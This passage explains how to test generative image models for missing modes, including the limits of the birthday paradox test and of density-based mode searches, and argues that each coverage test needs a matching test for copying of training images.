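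The birthday paradox test measures overall variety, so it is poor at finding a particular missing mode. If a model drops half of its modes, it can produce half as many images, but the batch size needed for an even chance of a duplicate falls by only 29%. The test's estimate of the number of distinct images also assumes that they are all equally likely. If a model returns one image 1% of the time, a batch of 400 will contain about four copies of it, however varied the other images are.

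### Modes that the real data also lack

All these tests compare the model with real examples, so they can't find a mode that is absent from both the training and test data. A mode of weight 0.00001 has a 0.55 probability of being absent from both 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The 3/N rule also applies to real data, so a mode missing from 60,000 independent draws very probably has a weight below 0.00005. The Good–Turing estimate gives the total weight of the missing modes, but not what they look like.

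Neither rule helps when the collection process leaves something out, such as faces in profile. Only data from another source would show what is missing.

An evaluator who can calculate the target density, as in some physics problems, can search for missing modes directly. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) starts many searches for peaks of the density from scattered points, estimates the probability around each peak, and checks which peaks the model's samples reach. In one example, the model missed 46% of the probability, and the method estimated 46% without reference samples. Because the search can also miss a peak, the paper presents the result as an estimate, not a bound, and adds a check for an incomplete search.

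### Pairing each coverage test with a test for copying

A program that copies the training set covers every mode in it and does very well on all of these tests. In the reweighting test of Ravuri and colleagues, for example, the ImageNet training set scored 1.14, where 1 is perfect, and a diffusion model with guidance scored 1.79. Evaluators therefore need a copying test alongside each coverage test, and can often use the same computation for both.

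| Coverage test | Copying test to pair with it |
|---|---|
| Class counts | The one-third rule for distances to training images, applied within each class |
| Recall, coverage score and reweighting | Whether samples lie closer to the training images than held-out images do |
| FID and FLD | FLD on the training images minus FLD on the test images |
| Classifier | Whether it labels training images as generated more often than held-out ones |
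| Birthday test | Whether the duplicates also match a training image |

Jiralerspong and colleagues compared several copying tests by mixing altered copies of training images into a generated set. The FLD difference, which is negative when a model is biased towards its training images, detected the copies under every alteration. A test based on distances to the training images detected copies with all but the largest alterations, but only when they made up a substantial share of the set. The difference between training and test FID changed erratically and by small amounts.

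Among the ImageNet models compared, DiT-XL/2 had both the best FLD (1.98) and the most negative difference (−0.99). A model can therefore be the best at covering new images and still favour its training set the most.

The evaluator should also apply the copying test within each class, because Merger and Goldt found that networks copy isolated images most. If a class makes up 0.5% of 10,000 samples and all 50 of its samples are copies, they add only 0.5% to the overall copying rate, and the class count still looks correct.
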